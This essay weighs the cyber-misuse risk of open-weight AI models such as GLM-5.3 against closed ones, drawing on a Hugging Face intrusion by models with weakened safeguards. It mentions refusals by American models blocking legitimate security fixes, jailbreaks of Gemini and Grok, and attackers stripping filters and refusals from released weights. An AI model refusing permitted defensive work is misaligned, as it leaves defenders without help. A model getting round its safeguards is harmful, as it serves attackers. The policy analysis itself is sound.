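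A Western open-weight model would have offered the same advantages if it had been capable enough and had not refused to read the log. Closed models can also serve known defenders better than they did that week. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams more access to its models' cyber abilities.

The attack also provides some evidence about real defences, which the institutes' simulation left out. Hugging Face had staff and monitoring systems, and capable models with weakened safeguards still got in and stayed for days before it stopped them. Those models were stronger than any open-weight model at the time. If the lag of six to seven months holds, open-weight models could reach GPT-5.6 Sol's level in early 2027, and their users won't need OpenAI's permission to switch off the filters. (AISI warns that the past lag may not predict whether open-weight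 models will repeat the large advances closed ones made in 2026.)

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main argument for caution is that releasing weights is permanent. The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse by suspending accounts, adding a filter or withdrawing the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. Z.ai could not take similar steps with copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. AISI says that releasing the weights of models with dangerous abilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

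A developer also has to make this decision before it knows everything the model can do. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software that turns a model into an agent. That software keeps improving, so a model that passes a test at release may be more dangerous a year later.

The permanence of an open-weight release matters less in cybersecurity than in biology, because old attacks lose value as companies repair their software and newer models overtake the released one. Knowledge about making a pathogen stays useful for longer. Misjudging a model's biological abilities could therefore do harm for many years, which is a reason to require stronger evidence of safety in biology, even though the evidence of danger is weaker there.

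Supporters of open release answer that closed models aren't secure either. FAR.AI jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cheaply, and people have used Claude in real attacks. This is a good reason not to equate "closed" with "safe", but a less convincing argument that openness adds no risk. The developer of a closed model can patch a jailbreak after discovering it, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the same testers.

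Another argument is that limits on closed models no longer achieve much. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* treats the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from criminals. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, made a similar point to Hall, arguing that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop attackers elsewhere from getting comparable models.

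This argument is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have. If GLM-5.3 will write a particular exploit, a refusal by Claude mostly inconveniences honest users. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only closed models have, because withholding them still gives defenders some months to prepare. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews cover only certain closed models, so they give no warning about the next open release.

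David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued after the Hugging Face attack that American models shouldn't refuse work that Chinese models readily do. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he cited 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi K3's weights, so the advantage in that case came from weaker refusals, not open weights. An American developer of closed models could offer the same help by relaxing its filters for everyone or checking who its customers are.

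Checking customers can also make access harder for legitimate users. Foerster says that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than researchers who work on defence, and open-weight models give these academics an alternative. Small companies may also have trouble if they have to prove during an attack that they are defenders.

The main disagreement is whether cheap models that rarely refuse help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told reporters that the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't, and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Firefox result supports Papadatos, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while every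 user has to install the update. Hugging Face did benefit as a defender, but a well-staffed technology company can use GLM-5.2 in ways that most hospitals can't, so the balance may differ between targets.

### Chinese origin, weak refusal and openness

Changing one fact about GLM-5.3 at a time helps separate the possible sources of risk. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

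| Change to GLM-5.3 | Skilled attacker | Casual user with bad intentions |
|---|---|---|
| An American company releases the same weights | No difference | No difference |
| The weights stay open, but the trained refusals are much stronger | Slightly less risk, since the attacker can remove them | Noticeably less risk |
| The weights stay private, with weak filters | Somewhat less risk, since the host can suspend accounts and fix jailbreaks | Somewhat less risk |
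| The weights stay private, with strong filters | Much less risk | Much less risk |

Chinese origin adds little by itself to the kinds of misuse discussed here, because a criminal can get the same exploit from a model's weights whichever country the model came from. Origin matters indirectly, because Chinese companies currently release the most capable open-weight models. In December 2026, by Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the leading closed models than the best Chinese one was. Without Chinese releases, the same concerns would have applied to a somewhat weaker model.

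Weak refusals add some risk, mostly from people who wouldn't alter a model's weights or look for an altered copy. They are mainly a convenience for the skilled groups behind the most serious attacks. The group that Hunt.io found was also able to use Claude.

The combination of open weights and high capability probably adds the most to misuse. Releasing the weights removes the filters, account suspensions and later repairs that could stop a determined attacker, and the developer can't restore them. The added risk was probably small for the open-weight models of 2024, which couldn't do much that an attacker needed. It is larger for GLM-5.3, which can build working browser exploits, but there is no published count of real attacks yet to show how much harm has resulted.
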